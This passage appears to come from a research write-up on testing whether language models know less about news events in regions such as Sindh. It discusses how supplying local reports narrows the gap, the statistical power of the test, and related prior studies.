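With questions in English, the gap falls from 35 points to 10 once the model reads local reports, so the inherited effect is 25 points. With questions in Sindhi, the gap falls from 42 points to 18, so the effect is 24 points and hardly depends on the language of the question. The remaining gap is 8 points wider in Sindhi, which suggests that the difference comes from the model's weak Sindhi rather than from missing news.

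The subtraction removes some of the biases described above. If questions about the floods in Sindh are harder to answer, that lowers both Sindh figures and largely cancels out. Questions written by local experts may favour local reports, but they would do so in Bavaria too. The subtraction doesn't correct for models reading Sindhi less well than German, which would make the inherited effect look too small. The researchers could check for this by also supplying the local reports in English translation.

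The rows without reports show what the model remembers. In this example, local reports narrow the gap but English ones don't, so the model and the English reports lack the same facts about Sindh. If English reports had narrowed it just as much, that would mean the English-language press had published the facts but the model had failed to learn or recall them. But only an experiment that changed the training text could show what caused the gap in memory.

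The test would need a fair number of events. With 100 independent questions per cell, chance alone could move the 25-point effect by about 16 points in either direction. With 400 per cell, it could move the effect by about 8 points. Asking the same questions with each set of reports should reduce that uncertainty.

Existing studies mostly test models without giving them news reports. Almeida and colleagues, Afolabi and colleagues, and Hupkes and Bogoychev varied both the place and the language of the question, but none matched events by size. Nemkova varied the country but asked only in English, and later supplied event counts instead of reports.

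Far fewer tests give the model reports to read. Sharma and colleagues and Ki and colleagues supplied documents in different languages but did not compare regions. Hasan and colleagues supplied passages only for Bengali topics, and Cao and colleagues added local news only for Chinese companies. Li and colleagues varied all three factors, but they used state-media articles and questions about disputed territory. None of these tests had a model read independent local reporting on matched events in places such as Sindh.
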